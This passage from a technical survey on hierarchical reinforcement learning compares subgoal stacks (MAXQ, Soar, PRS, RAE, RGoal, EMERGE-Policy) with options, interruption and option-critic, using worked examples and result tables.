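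Learning speed followed a similar pattern. Dietterich tested the methods on a harder taxi task, in which a fifth of the moves go astray and the passenger sometimes changes destination, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With abstraction, MAXQ-Q reached the best policy its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 actions, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as many to do as well. Without abstraction, MAXQ-Q started better than ordinary Q-learning but took longer to converge. In a second test, on a 10-by-10 maze with a different goal each time, MAXQ-Q with abstraction was about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning, but without abstraction it was much slower.

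In a third test, on a version of Parr and Russell's maze, almost no information could be left out, and MAXQ-Q needed 52,043 values while ordinary Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. Dietterich still found that MAXQ-Q learned about ten times as fast. The restrictions on what each subtask may do seem to have helped a lot by themselves. But the two programs also explored differently, and Dietterich chose MAXQ-Q's starting values carefully, so the hierarchy may not account for all of the speedup.

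Abstraction can also fail when a subtask leaves out a fact that seems irrelevant. Suppose the taxi has a fuel tank and loses 20 points if it runs dry. Navigate can do nothing about fuel, but it still needs the fuel level to predict the penalty, which arrives during one of its moves. Every subtask then has to keep track of fuel. Dietterich's remedy is for the programmer to divide the rewards by hand, so that Navigate accounts for the penalty for driving and Root for the penalty for running dry.

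### What the designer has to fix

MAXQ learns what each subtask does, but the designer decides which subtasks exist, when they end, and which of them may call which. During a run, only the contents of the stack change. The taxi task has eleven possible non-empty stacks between actions: Root alone, Root with Get or Put on top, and either of those pairs with Navigate to one of four locations on top. Dietterich compares designing the hierarchy by hand to early work on belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on each other. Experts first drew these diagrams by hand, and researchers later found ways to learn them from data.

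Termination predicates are easy to get wrong. Suppose a robot has to go from one room to a goal in the next, and the designer gives it one subtask for each room. The first subtask ends when the robot leaves the first room. If the second ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room, and both count as success, the robot will often learn to go back through the nearest door. The first subtask then sends it forward again, and the cycle can repeat forever. The designer can prevent this by counting only reaching the goal as success in the second subtask.

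The designer also can't tell a MAXQ subtask to do something for a fixed number of steps, because the subtask has no internal memory to count with. It has to end when the world is in a certain state. Parr and Russell's machine for backing away from an obstacle takes one step back and then five to the side, which is a small fixed plan inside a larger program. Dietterich replaced this machine with a subtask for moving at least one square back and three to the side, and passed it the starting position so it could tell when it was done.

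For the robot with the parcel, a designer could let the subtask for opening the door call one for fetching the key. This works if the designer knows where keys can be. But suppose there are two locked doors, and the key to the first is behind the second in some layouts, while the key to the second is behind the first in others. The hierarchy would need calls in both directions, and MAXQ forbids such a loop even though the robot needs only one of the two calls in any given layout. The designer could add extra copies of the subtasks, but would have to decide in advance how long a chain of locked doors the robot might face.

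## Stacks that grow when the agent meets an obstacle

A MAXQ designer decides in advance which subtasks may call which. Other systems instead create a subgoal when the agent gets stuck. One of the oldest is Soar, a general program for building agents that dates from the early 1980s.

### Impasses in Soar

A Soar agent acts by selecting operators. An operator can be a movement, such as turning left, or an internal step, such as looking up a fact in memory. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how if-then rules propose operators that suit the situation, compare them, and carry out the selected one. The comparisons are preferences, such as "A is better than B", and a fixed procedure uses them to pick an operator. If the rules don't settle what to do, the agent has reached an impasse.

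| Impasse | What has happened | Example with the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | No rule covers locked doors |
| Operator tie or conflict | Rules propose several operators but don't settle which is best | The robot could fetch the key or take the corridor |
| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next | The robot has selected "fetch the key", which no rule can carry out in one go |

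An impasse can also occur without an obstacle, because an operator stays selected while a slow movement finishes. In that case the agent usually just waits.

When the agent reaches an impasse, Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace for resolving it. Soar's developers have also called this a "subgoal". In the substate, the agent can read everything in the older states, and it proposes and selects operators as before. If it reaches another impasse, Soar adds another substate, so the states form a stack.

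An agent can use a substate to plan. Suppose the robot is at the locked door and its rules propose both fetching the key and taking the corridor. In the substate, it can simulate each route and count the steps. Fetching the key, returning and walking through the door takes 14 steps, while the corridor takes 9. The robot then creates a preference for the corridor, which breaks the tie, and Soar removes the substate.

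Soar also turns the result into a new rule, a form of learning called chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find which facts in older states the result depended on. These facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The robot might learn to prefer the corridor whenever it is at a locked door without the key and the distances are the same as before. The next time this happens, the rule fires immediately, so the robot doesn't need a substate. The stack grows less often as the agent gains experience.

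Chunking only works if the decisions in the substate are deterministic, since the same reasoning must always lead to the same result. This excludes decisions based on reinforcement learning, for which Soar uses rules that attach an expected reward to an operator. Soar adjusts these estimates as rewards arrive, and each substate can have its own rewards. The estimates only affect choices that the other preferences leave open, so a designer can write a rule against collisions and let the agent learn how fast to approach an object.

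An agent with a long stack can still drop its latest errand. The Soar manual describes a decision loop that checks states from oldest to newest on every cycle and stops as soon as it can make a new decision. If it makes that decision in an older state, Soar removes the substates created after that state. In Laird's example, an agent building a tower can't decide which block to move, and a person takes away all the blocks but one. Only one operator remains, so the agent selects it and the impasse ends. Similarly, the parcel robot could drop the key errand as soon as it observes that somebody has opened the door.

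Soar learns nothing when an outside event ends an impasse like this, because the agent's own reasoning didn't produce the answer. Sometimes the impasse remains but the facts behind the work in the substate change. For example, the robot may have recorded a route to the key before somebody moved the key. Soar tracks which facts in older states such records depend on. If one changes, it discards the substate and starts a new one.

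### Separate stacks for separate tasks

Some obstacles have nothing to do with the current task. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, imagine a robot fetching a wrench for an astronaut on a space station when it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. The robot deals with the fault first, then goes back to fetching the wrench. Their Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) controlled Flakey, a robot at SRI, and they report that Flakey could do much of what the scenario requires, including navigating and handling faults.

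Georgeff and Lansky objected to settling a whole plan in advance for several reasons. Some information is available only once the plan is under way. A person driving to the airport, for example, finds out during the trip which lane to take and when to slow down. Planning can also take longer than the situation allows. Although some planners could replan when a step failed, they couldn't put the original goal aside for a more urgent one.

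PRS instead has a library of procedures that people wrote in advance. Each has a condition for when it is useful and a body of subgoals. PRS picks a procedure, finds a way to achieve its first subgoal, acts on that, and leaves the details of the later subgoals open.

*Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) applies PRS to faults in the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation. Its version of PRS can have several stacks at once. Each stack, called an "intention", holds a procedure that PRS has decided to carry out and the further procedures it is using to do so. PRS pushes the procedure for a subgoal onto the stack of the intention in which the subgoal came up, but it starts a new intention when an alarm or another outside event triggers a procedure.

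By default, PRS puts a new intention ahead of the existing ones and returns to those when the new one is finished. It can also suspend an intention until a condition holds. In one of Georgeff and Ingrand's examples, PRS has suspended one intention until the pressure in a fuel tank falls below a threshold. A second intention has just posted the subgoal of connecting two parts of the shuttle, and PRS is using a third to decide how to connect them. With a single stack, an agent waiting for the pressure to fall could do other work only by putting new tasks on top of the waiting one.

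PRS selects procedures by matching their conditions against known facts and goals without further reasoning, which keeps reaction times short. Designers can add procedures that reason about which option to choose or which intention to carry out first, but these slow down decisions. PRS can interrupt these procedures too.

Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents of this kind, in 1996. It also gives each intention its own stack of plans. The original language represents a new goal as an event that triggers a plan. It doesn't record the condition the agent is trying to bring about, and it has no built-in way to try another plan when one fails. A later language, CAN, added both features.

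### Replacing a method that fails

RAE, the acting program of Patra and colleagues, is based on PRS and makes retrying part of its main loop. It keeps one stack for each task or event that it has to handle and takes the stacks in turn. For each one, it looks at the current line of the method in the top entry:

- If the line is an action that is still running, RAE moves on to the next stack.
- If the action is finished, RAE goes to the next line. After the last line, it pops the entry and continues with the method below.
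- If the line is a subtask, RAE observes the world, selects a method for the subtask, and pushes a new entry.
- If the action has failed, or no method is available for the subtask, RAE looks for another way to do the task in the top entry.

Patra and colleagues give an example from search and rescue, in which a ground robot needs supplies. One method for getting them is to drive back to the base and restock. The other is to find the nearest robot with medicine, drive there, and take some. If no robot has medicine, the second method fails, and RAE replaces it with the first.

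When RAE meets an obstacle, it usually replaces a stack entry rather than adding one. It pushes a subgoal when a method calls for it, so the parcel robot would fetch the key only if somebody had written a method that includes this step. RAE also rules out a failed method while the task's entry stays on the stack, even if the cause of the failure is gone. Patra and colleagues acknowledge that such a method may be worth retrying.

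Without planning or learning, RAE takes the first applicable method in the order the designer set. *Integrating Acting, Planning and Learning in Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) adds two kinds of learning. In the first, the program learns which method suits which situation, from the agent's experience or from the results of simulated planning, so the designer still has to write the methods but no longer has to rank them. In the second, it learns to estimate how well a simulation will turn out, so that the planner, UPOM, can cut it short. Patra and colleagues also let the program learn values for a method's parameters. They report that planning and learning made RAE's actions significantly more efficient and reliable.

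### RGoal: learning when to push

RGoal, the program of Ichisugi and colleagues, learns from rewards which subgoals to push and when. The designer supplies only a set of landmarks, which are states that can serve as goals or subgoals. Each landmark has a subroutine for reaching it from anywhere. Any subroutine can call any other, so calls can form loops, which MAXQ forbids. But each subroutine has to end in a single state, so a condition like "key in hand", which can be true in many places, can't directly serve as a subgoal.

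RGoal turns the original decision problem into a larger one. Its states are pairs (s, g), where s is the state of the world and g is the current subgoal. The agent has two kinds of actions:

- An ordinary action a changes the world from s to s′ with the usual probability and reward, and leaves g as it is.
- A call Cₘ changes the subgoal from g to the landmark m. It leaves the world as it is and earns a fixed reward R_C, which is −1 in the experiments.

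An RGoal agent calls a subgoal when its estimates favour doing so, or sometimes by chance. It has no separate test for obstacles. If it has only a poor estimate for the direct route, calling a landmark it knows how to reach can look better.

The program starts with the final goal G as its current subgoal and an empty stack. It then repeats these steps until the agent reaches G:

1. If the agent has reached its current subgoal, pop the stack and make the popped entry the current subgoal.
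2. Otherwise, choose an action. If it is a call, push the current subgoal onto the stack and make m the current subgoal. If it is an ordinary action, carry it out.
3. Choose the next action and use its value to correct the estimate for the previous one.

There is no discounting. If G is the only entry below the current subgoal g, the value of an action splits into two parts:

Q_G((s, g), a) = Q(s, g, a) + V_G(g)

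Q(s, g, a) is the total reward the agent can expect until it reaches g, and V_G(g) is the total it can expect from g to G. A deeper stack adds one V term for each additional subgoal. None of these V terms depends on a, because the agent will continue from g whichever action it takes now.

RGoal chooses actions at random, giving better ones a higher probability. The probability of a is proportional to exp(βQ_G((s, g), a)), where a larger β makes the agent favour the best action more strongly. Since exp(βV_G(g)) multiplies the figure for every action, it cancels:

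π(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, g, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, g, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Suppose the agent can only go north or south on its way to landmark m. The trip to m contributes −3 to the value if the agent goes north and −5 if it goes south, and the trip from m to G contributes another −10. The values are −13 and −15, and with β = 1 the agent goes north about 88% of the time. If the trip from m to G contributed −40, the values would be −43 and −45 and the probability would still be 88%, so the agent can ignore everything below the top of the stack when it chooses.

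This works only because the agent cannot pop the top subgoal, m, before reaching it. If it could give up on m, the value of doing so would not include V_G(m), so the term would no longer cancel, and the agent would have to know what is below m on the stack to make the comparison.

The drawback is that the agent can't reconsider its subgoal. If a shortcut opens up and puts G two steps away, the agent still heads for m. It could call the subroutine for G, but its estimate for that call includes the trip from G back to m, even though the task would end at G. With more experience, it can learn not to head for m in the first place.

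The same cancellation gives the learning rule. RGoal uses Sarsa, a standard method that corrects the value of an action with the reward r and the value of the next action a′. When the agent calls m, its expected route changes from s → g → G to s → m → g → G. The last leg is the same in both, so V_G(g) drops out, leaving

Q(s, g, a) ← Q(s, g, a) + α [r + Q(s′, g′, a′) + V_g(g′) − Q(s, g, a)]

Here g′ is the subgoal after the action, V_g(g′) is the value of the trip from g′ to g, and α is the learning rate. For an ordinary action, g′ equals g, so V_g(g′) is zero and the rule is standard Sarsa.

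For example, suppose the estimate for calling m is −50, and the rewards are −6 for the trip to m, −5 for the trip from m to g, and −1 for the call itself. These add up to −12. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from −50 toward −12, to −46.2.

The Q-value table doesn't include the final goal G, so different tasks can share what the agent learns, much as different callers can share a learned subtask in MAXQ.

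### The 20-landmark maze

Ichisugi and colleagues tested RGoal in a grid maze with 20 landmarks. Each episode had a new start and goal, picked at random from the landmarks. The penalty was 1 for a straight move or a collision with a wall and √2 for a diagonal move. The agent could make calls only at landmarks. The score was the number of episodes completed per step, averaged over 10 trials. Calls and returns didn't count as steps.

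The first experiment varied the limit on stack depth. With a limit of 0, the agent couldn't call any subroutines, so it used ordinary reinforcement learning without a hierarchy. With a limit of 1, it could call a subroutine, but that subroutine couldn't call another. Deeper stacks generally led to faster learning because they gave the agent more chances to reuse subroutines, although it learned slightly more slowly with a limit of 100 than with a limit of 4.

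The agent without calls had the best final score, because a route through landmarks is often a little longer than the best direct route and, with β fixed at 1, the agent with calls kept making some by chance. When Ichisugi and colleagues started with a small β and then raised it, even an agent that could make calls eventually learned the best policy, which makes none. In this maze, the stack helped the agent only while it was learning.

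In the second experiment, the agent first practised on only the 60 trips, out of a possible 380, whose start and goal were within a distance of eight. The longer it practised on these, the faster it then learned the full set.

The third experiment tested "thought-mode", in which the agent simulates episodes before it moves. The simulation changes only the estimates for calls. After 2 million steps of practice on short trips, an agent with enough simulated episodes found approximate routes for unfamiliar tasks almost immediately, though the score counted only steps in the maze and not simulated ones.

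None of these experiments shows that the agent needs to remember its intermediate subgoals. Ichisugi and colleagues give no scores for their version without a stack, but it isn't very surprising that that version works. In RGoal, the entries below the top of the stack don't affect what the agent does until it reaches its current subgoal, and it can then choose a new route from there. The benefit in the maze may therefore come mostly from reusing short trips.

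### Recovery subgoals in EMERGE-Policy

EMERGE-Policy, a robot system that Fang, Yu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines a list of steps with a stack for repairs. A large language model breaks an instruction into an ordered list of subgoals. Each subgoal specifies an object, the change the robot should bring about, and a test for whether it has succeeded. Separate models control the robot's movements. After each subgoal, the system runs the test and moves on to the next subgoal if the robot has passed.

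If the robot fails, the language model writes a diagnosis and pushes a recovery subgoal onto what Fang and colleagues call the Branch Stack. The robot works on the top entry. When it succeeds, the system removes that entry and resumes the list. The language model revises the list only if recovery keeps failing, for example twice in a row. If a cup slips from the gripper, the model might add a subgoal to pick it up again and leave the rest of the plan unchanged.

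Fang and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on two harder variants. LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as the lighting, camera position and layout, and LIBERO-Pro includes instructions that state the task only implicitly. They used two existing models for the robot's movements, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, without further training. The table compares how often each model succeeded alone and as part of EMERGE-Policy.

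| Test | Movement model | By itself | In EMERGE-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Cosmos Policy | 82.2% | 93.9% |
| LIBERO-Pro, explicit instructions | π0.5 | 52.8% | 72.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro, implicit instructions | π0.5 | 20.8% | 77.8% |

The gains on LIBERO are small because there was little room to improve. The largest gain, on implicit instructions, may come more from a language model interpreting the instruction than from recovery from failures. The comparison is also uneven, because on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro, EMERGE-Policy's planner had five extra cameras, and Fang and colleagues gave the system more steps per task than the benchmarks normally allow.

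On RoboDojo, a much harder simulated test for two-armed robots, EMERGE-Policy succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for π0.5 and 14.9% for the best competing system. EMERGE-Policy ranked first on tasks that require memory, with 22.5% against 12.1% for the runner-up.

The experiment that came closest to testing recovery used a real robot that stacked paper cups into a pyramid. When the experimenters interrupted it and took apart part of the pyramid, it still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 94% normally. This suggests that the system can repair its work. But the experimenters didn't test a version without the Branch Stack, so it is unclear whether replanning after every failure would have done as well.

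Fang and colleagues did remove other parts of the system on LIBERO-Plus, where the full version scored 93.9%. Success fell to 85.6% without the component that scores outcomes, and to 91.2% without the parts that monitor the robot and verify its results. Success was 88.3% without the model that predicts an action's outcome, but that version also used π0.5 instead of Cosmos Policy for the movements.

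None of these tests isolates the effect of the stack. Removing the checks probably affects the stack, since a failed check triggers a recovery subgoal, but the drop of 2.7 points could equally come from losing the checks themselves. Fang and colleagues also caution that their comparisons with the movement models don't show which component caused the gains. A test of the stack would have to keep the checks, cameras and step limits the same, and have the language model rewrite the whole list after each failure instead of pushing a recovery subgoal.

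## The case for choosing again at every step

An RGoal agent has to reach its current subgoal even if a shortcut to the final goal opens up on the way. A MAXQ agent can leave a subtask early, but only when a termination predicate on its stack becomes true. There is a simple argument against both restrictions. In a Markov decision process, the agent's previous subgoal doesn't affect the outcome of an action, so at least one optimal policy chooses every action from the current state alone. If the state includes everything relevant, remembering a subgoal can't improve on that policy, but it can keep the agent pursuing the subgoal after it has stopped being useful.

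Subgoals are still useful on this view, because finding the optimal policy can take a lot of computation or experience. The agent should use subtasks to work out the value of its choices, and then choose again at every step.

### Options

Sutton and colleagues made this argument precise with a general kind of subtask called an option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
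- a policy π, which picks actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability β(s) that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s.

Suppose a robot has an option for docking with its battery charger. The initiation set contains the states where the charger is visible, and the policy steers the robot towards it. The termination probability β is 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, and 0 otherwise.

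A primitive action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way. An option is "Markov" if its policy π and termination condition β depend only on the current state, so it can't time out after a fixed number of steps.

In call-and-return execution, the agent chooses an option, runs it until it ends, and chooses again. It can learn the value Q(s, o) of starting option o in state s by Q-learning, much as Parr and Russell's agent learns the value of a choice. If the option ends in state s′ after k steps, with a total discounted reward of r along the way, the update is

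Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. If the parcel robot already has accurate values for the states at the key, its estimate for fetching the key from the locked door moves towards −14, for the 14 steps of that route.

### Computing values with options

Options can make values much quicker to compute. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, in which a third of moves go in a wrong direction. Each room has two ready-made options, one for walking to each of its hallways. The planner repeatedly sweeps over all the states and updates each one's value:

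V(s) ← max [R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

The maximum is over options. R(s, o) is the expected discounted reward while o runs, and P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that o ends in s′, discounted for how long that takes.

With primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep. When the goal was in a hallway and the planner used the hallway options, two sweeps were enough for the whole grid. When the goal was inside a room, the hallway options couldn't reach it by themselves, but together with the primitive actions they gave good values everywhere by the fourth sweep. However, earlier research had found that adding long options can slow this kind of planning if the initial values are too optimistic.

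The agent doesn't even have to run an option to learn its value. After each action, it can update every Markov option that would have picked the same action in that state:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o)]

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

Here r is the reward for a single step, and U is the value of arriving in s′ with option o running. The option then either continues or ends, in which case the agent takes the best option available. Sutton and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values if the options' policies are deterministic and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the four rooms, an agent that moved entirely at random learned the values of the hallway options without selecting one.

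### The interruption theorem

Once the agent has these values, it can use them to check whether to continue with its current option. Let μ be a policy for choosing options, and let Q^μ(s, o) be the value of running o from s to its end and then following μ. The value of choosing afresh in s is

V^μ(s) = Σ μ(s, o′) Q^μ(s, o′)

where μ(s, o′) is the probability that μ picks o′. The agent interrupts a Markov option o in state s if

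Q^μ(s, o) < V^μ(s)

Suppose the parcel robot is halfway to the key when it sees somebody open the door. If it continues, it needs 3 steps to reach the key, 6 to return to the door and 2 to reach the parcel, so continuing is worth −11. If it turns round, it needs 3 steps to reach the door and 2 to reach the parcel, so switching is worth −5. The robot therefore stops going for the key, although it hasn't met the key option's termination condition.

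Sutton, Singh and colleagues proved in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* that this rule never makes the agent worse off. Let μ′ be a policy that chooses options as μ does, but interrupts them according to the rule. Then V^μ′(s) ≥ V^μ(s) for every state s, with strict inequality for every state from which the agent has some chance of interrupting an option.

The proof begins with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and follows μ from then on. If it doesn't interrupt, it does what it would have done under μ. If it interrupts in state s, its expected reward from there is V^μ(s). Under μ, the option would either have ended in s, which is also worth V^μ(s), or continued, which is worth less, Q^μ(s, o). Allowing one interruption therefore can't lower the agent's expected reward. The same reasoning applies to the second option, then the third, and so on. In the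 limit, the agent follows μ′ throughout.

The agent doesn't have to interrupt everywhere the rule allows. If its value estimates are accurate in only some states, it can interrupt only in those states and the guarantee still holds.

### Demonstrations

In one demonstration by Sutton and colleagues, an agent has to cross a two-dimensional space as quickly as possible in steps of length 0.01. The space has seven landmarks, including one at the goal. Each landmark has a controller that moves the agent straight toward it but works only within a certain distance.

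| How the agent travels | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Runs each option to its landmark | 600 |
| Interrupts options when switching is worth more | 474 |
| Takes the best path in primitive actions | 425 |

The interrupting agent takes a shorter route because it can turn towards the next landmark before reaching the current one. This removes 126 of the 175 extra steps that come from running every option to its end. The agent needs no new planning, because it uses the values it had already computed for the 600-step route.

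In another demonstration, the agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brings the mass to a stop at position 1. Another brings it to a stop at position 2, but works only from positions beyond 0.5. An agent that finishes running the first controller before switching slows the mass almost to a stop at position 1 and then speeds it up again, and needs over 200 steps in total. With interruption, the agent switches controllers while the mass is still moving and needs 121 steps.

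Both examples suit interruption well, since the landmarks and the stop at position 1 serve only to get the agent further. Sutton and colleagues also tried a larger problem, in which a plane has to photograph several sites and return before it runs out of fuel. The sky over each site switches between cloudy and clear at random, and the plane gets no reward for visiting a site when it is cloudy. The problem has about 24 billion combinations of state and action, but with options for flying to each site, the planner had to consider fewer than a million.

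Over 100 simulated missions, the agent that interrupted its flights earned significantly more than the one that completed them. Both beat a planner that assumed the weather would stay the same, searched for the best complete tour, and searched again whenever the weather changed. Only the difference between the first two agents measures the benefit of interruption, because the tour planner also ignored the chance that clouds would clear.

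### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires accurate values. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) shows how the rule can fail while the agent is still learning them. In its example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a poor option always gives 1/2. The agent starts by trying each option twice. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0, so the agent estimates its value at 0.

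The agent's rule for choosing options gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried, so it keeps proposing to try the good option again. But the interruption test compares the estimates without the bonus, and continuing with the poor option looks better, 1/2 against 0. The agent therefore never switches and never corrects its mistake, and it loses an average of 1/4 per step for as long as it runs. An agent that chose again at every step, using the same bonus, would return to the good option, and its total expected loss would grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. Liu and Jing also construct an opposite case, in which the test keeps the agent on the better option and prevents some wasted tries.

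The theorem also assumes that switching carries no penalty. If the penalty is c, the agent should switch only when V^μ(s) − c exceeds Q^μ(s, o). Deciding whether to switch can also take a lot of computation. Klissarov and colleagues point out that choosing an option may involve running a large network, planning with a model, or having a language model reason at length. They also note that the guarantee applies to options whose policies and termination conditions are fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that is still learning its options.

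### Polling

The extreme case of interruption is polling, in which the agent chooses again from all its options after every primitive action. If μ always picks the option with the highest value, polling and the interruption rule lead to the same behaviour, apart from ties, because a polling agent picks its current option again whenever that option is still the best.

A polling agent may never follow an option for more than one step at a time, but the options still determine the values it uses to choose. In the four rooms, the planner can compute those values in a few sweeps by treating each walk to a hallway as a single choice. The agent can then move one cell at a time and compare the hallways again after each move.

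Polling doesn't guarantee the best possible policy. In the landmark task, an agent that chooses again at every step can still only move straight towards one of the landmarks. Its values are also calculated as if it will run later options to their ends, so they underestimate how well it will do.

An agent can go further and choose among actions instead of options. Klissarov and colleagues describe a method called generalized policy improvement, which starts with several policies and an action-value function Qᵢ for each. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the largest value of

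max Qᵢ(s, a)

where the maximum is over the policies i. If the action values are accurate, the resulting policy does at least as well in every state as the best of the original ones. These policies have no initiation sets or termination conditions, so the agent has nothing to interrupt. Each policy contributes only its estimates of what the actions are worth.

### Learning when options should end

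A designer created the hallway and landmark options. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method for learning options from the task's rewards. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns their policies, their termination conditions, and the policy for choosing among them at the same time. It can start any option in any state.

After each action, the program does the following:

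1. It updates its estimate of what that action is worth under the current option, using U(s′, o) for the value of what follows.
2. It adjusts the option's policy to make valuable actions more likely.
3. It adjusts the probability that the option ends in the new state s′.
4. It ends the option with that probability, and if the option ends, it chooses another.

The third step depends on the option's advantage, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′), which measures how much better it is to continue than to choose again. If ϑ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine β, the update is

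ϑ ← ϑ − α (∂β(s′)/∂ϑ) A(s′, o)

The update raises the probability of ending the option when the advantage is negative and lowers it when the advantage is positive. Bacon and colleagues describe this as a gradual form of interruption, and *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) makes the same comparison.

In the four rooms, option-critic learned about as fast as methods without options, and its options were more likely to end near doorways, although nothing in the program marked doorways as useful. It also learned to play four Atari games, and in three of them it outperformed DQN, a deep-learning program that chooses only primitive actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one mostly for moving up and the other for moving down.

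### Why learned options shrink

Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options tended to get shorter during training. They had expected this, because primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so an agent that maximises reward does not need long options.

If V(s′) is the value of the best option, no option can have a positive advantage, so the update for β can only raise the probability of ending an option or leave it unchanged. To counter this, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage. For example, if the current option is worth 0.500 and the best one 0.505, the advantage changes from −0.005 to +0.005, and the update makes the current option last longer. Later methods penalize the agent for switching options. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies such a penalty to a language model that otherwise changes its active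 set of sub-networks too often to run efficiently on limited memory.

Options can also grow too long. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes option-critic agents in which one option never ends and covers the whole task. Such an agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning, as is an agent whose options last a single step.

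Options become very short even in a small maze. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, trained several versions of option-critic in the four-rooms maze for 5,000 episodes. In the original version, options lasted 1.46 steps on average, and the agent took 26.6 steps to reach the goal. The version with the longest options, at 27.3 steps each, took 68.7 steps. A version with a penalty for switching options found the shortest paths, at 19.1 steps, and its options lasted about 3 steps. A little persistence may therefore have helped, although the penalty also changes the values from which the agent learns. Ammoura and colleagues also show that the agent can't learn a useful penalty from reward alone, because a penalty can only reduce the total reward and the best one is therefore always zero.

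Liu and Jing tested whether option-critic benefits from options that last more than one step. They compared the usual agent with one that had to end its option after every step. They also trained a version of the second agent that took a random action 10% of the time while following an option. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000, averaged over 350 training runs and several kinds of random movement. None of the agents took random actions within options during the test.

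| Number of options | Learned endings | Ends every step | Ends every step, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Adding options helped a great deal, but it helped just as much when every option was limited to one step. Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a fault in how each option learns. An option's policy quickly settles on the first action that looks good in a state and then almost never tries another. In one of the mazes, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states. Adding options didn't improve any of them, but it made them less likely to all be wrong in the same state, which happened in only 3.9% of states with eight options. Taking random actions during training corrected this fault, and a single option then performed best.

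In a separate comparison, with a reward only at the goal and scores taken during training, the effect of learned endings varied with the number of options. With two options, the agent with learned endings needed 12% to 24% fewer steps than the one that ended its option every step, but with eight options it needed 11% to 37% more.

These results are evidence against committing to options learned this way, but they also show that such options may contribute little of their own. They are not evidence against the hallway options, which speed up planning because each one covers a whole room. Option-critic loses that benefit as its options shrink, because an option that ends after one step propagates values no further than a primitive action does. The agent in the landmark task keeps the benefit because it interrupts options only when it acts, and plans with options that run all the way to their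 landmarks.

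## When a subtask should be interrupted

How fast an agent reacts to a change depends on which conditions it checks and how often it checks them. A polling agent compares all its options after every action, so it can respond to any change that its value estimates cover. An agent with a stack may check only whether it has reached its current subgoal. But checking more often takes more computation, requires accurate values in more states, and gives errors in those values more chances to misdirect the agent.

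### Stale subgoals

A subgoal is stale if the agent is still pursuing it although it no longer serves the goal beneath it on the stack. Suppose the parcel robot has taken m of the 6 steps to the key when somebody opens the door. The robot can reach the parcel in m + 2 steps if it turns back, or in 14 − m steps if it fetches the key first. Fetching the key therefore wastes 12 − 2m steps, which is ten if the door opens after the robot's first step and two if it opens after the fifth.

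The 1999 version of Dietterich's MAXQ loop tests only the top entry on the stack, so the robot finishes the errand. The 2000 journal version tests every entry, so the robot turns back as soon as it observes the open door.

If the robot tests every entry, it runs three tests per step instead of one. The extra tests take almost no computation if the program can look up the answers in its current state. A physical robot also has to be able to see the door, which may be behind it.

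Even so, the journal version's loop detects only when a subtask is over, not when an unfinished one is no longer worth finishing.

| What happens on the way to the key | Robot that tests the top entry | Robot that tests every entry | Robot that compares accurate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody hands the robot the key | Returns to the door | Returns to the door | Returns to the door |
| Somebody opens the door | Fetches the key | Returns to the door | Returns to the door |
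| Somebody opens a short cut to the parcel | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Takes the short cut |

### The passenger who changes destination

Dietterich designed the harder version of the taxi task so that the best policy would not fit the hierarchy. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3.

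Suppose the passenger gets in at R, asks for B, and switches to Y after the first move. The stack is Navigate(B) / Put / Root. None of these subtasks is over, because the taxi isn't at B and the passenger is still inside, so even the journal version's loop keeps the taxi driving to B. Only when it arrives can Put call Navigate(Y). If no moves go astray, the taxi makes 6 more moves to B and then 7 to Y, although Y was 3 moves away when the passenger switched. A designer who foresaw this could make Navigate end when the destination changes, but would have to do the same for every other change that might matter.

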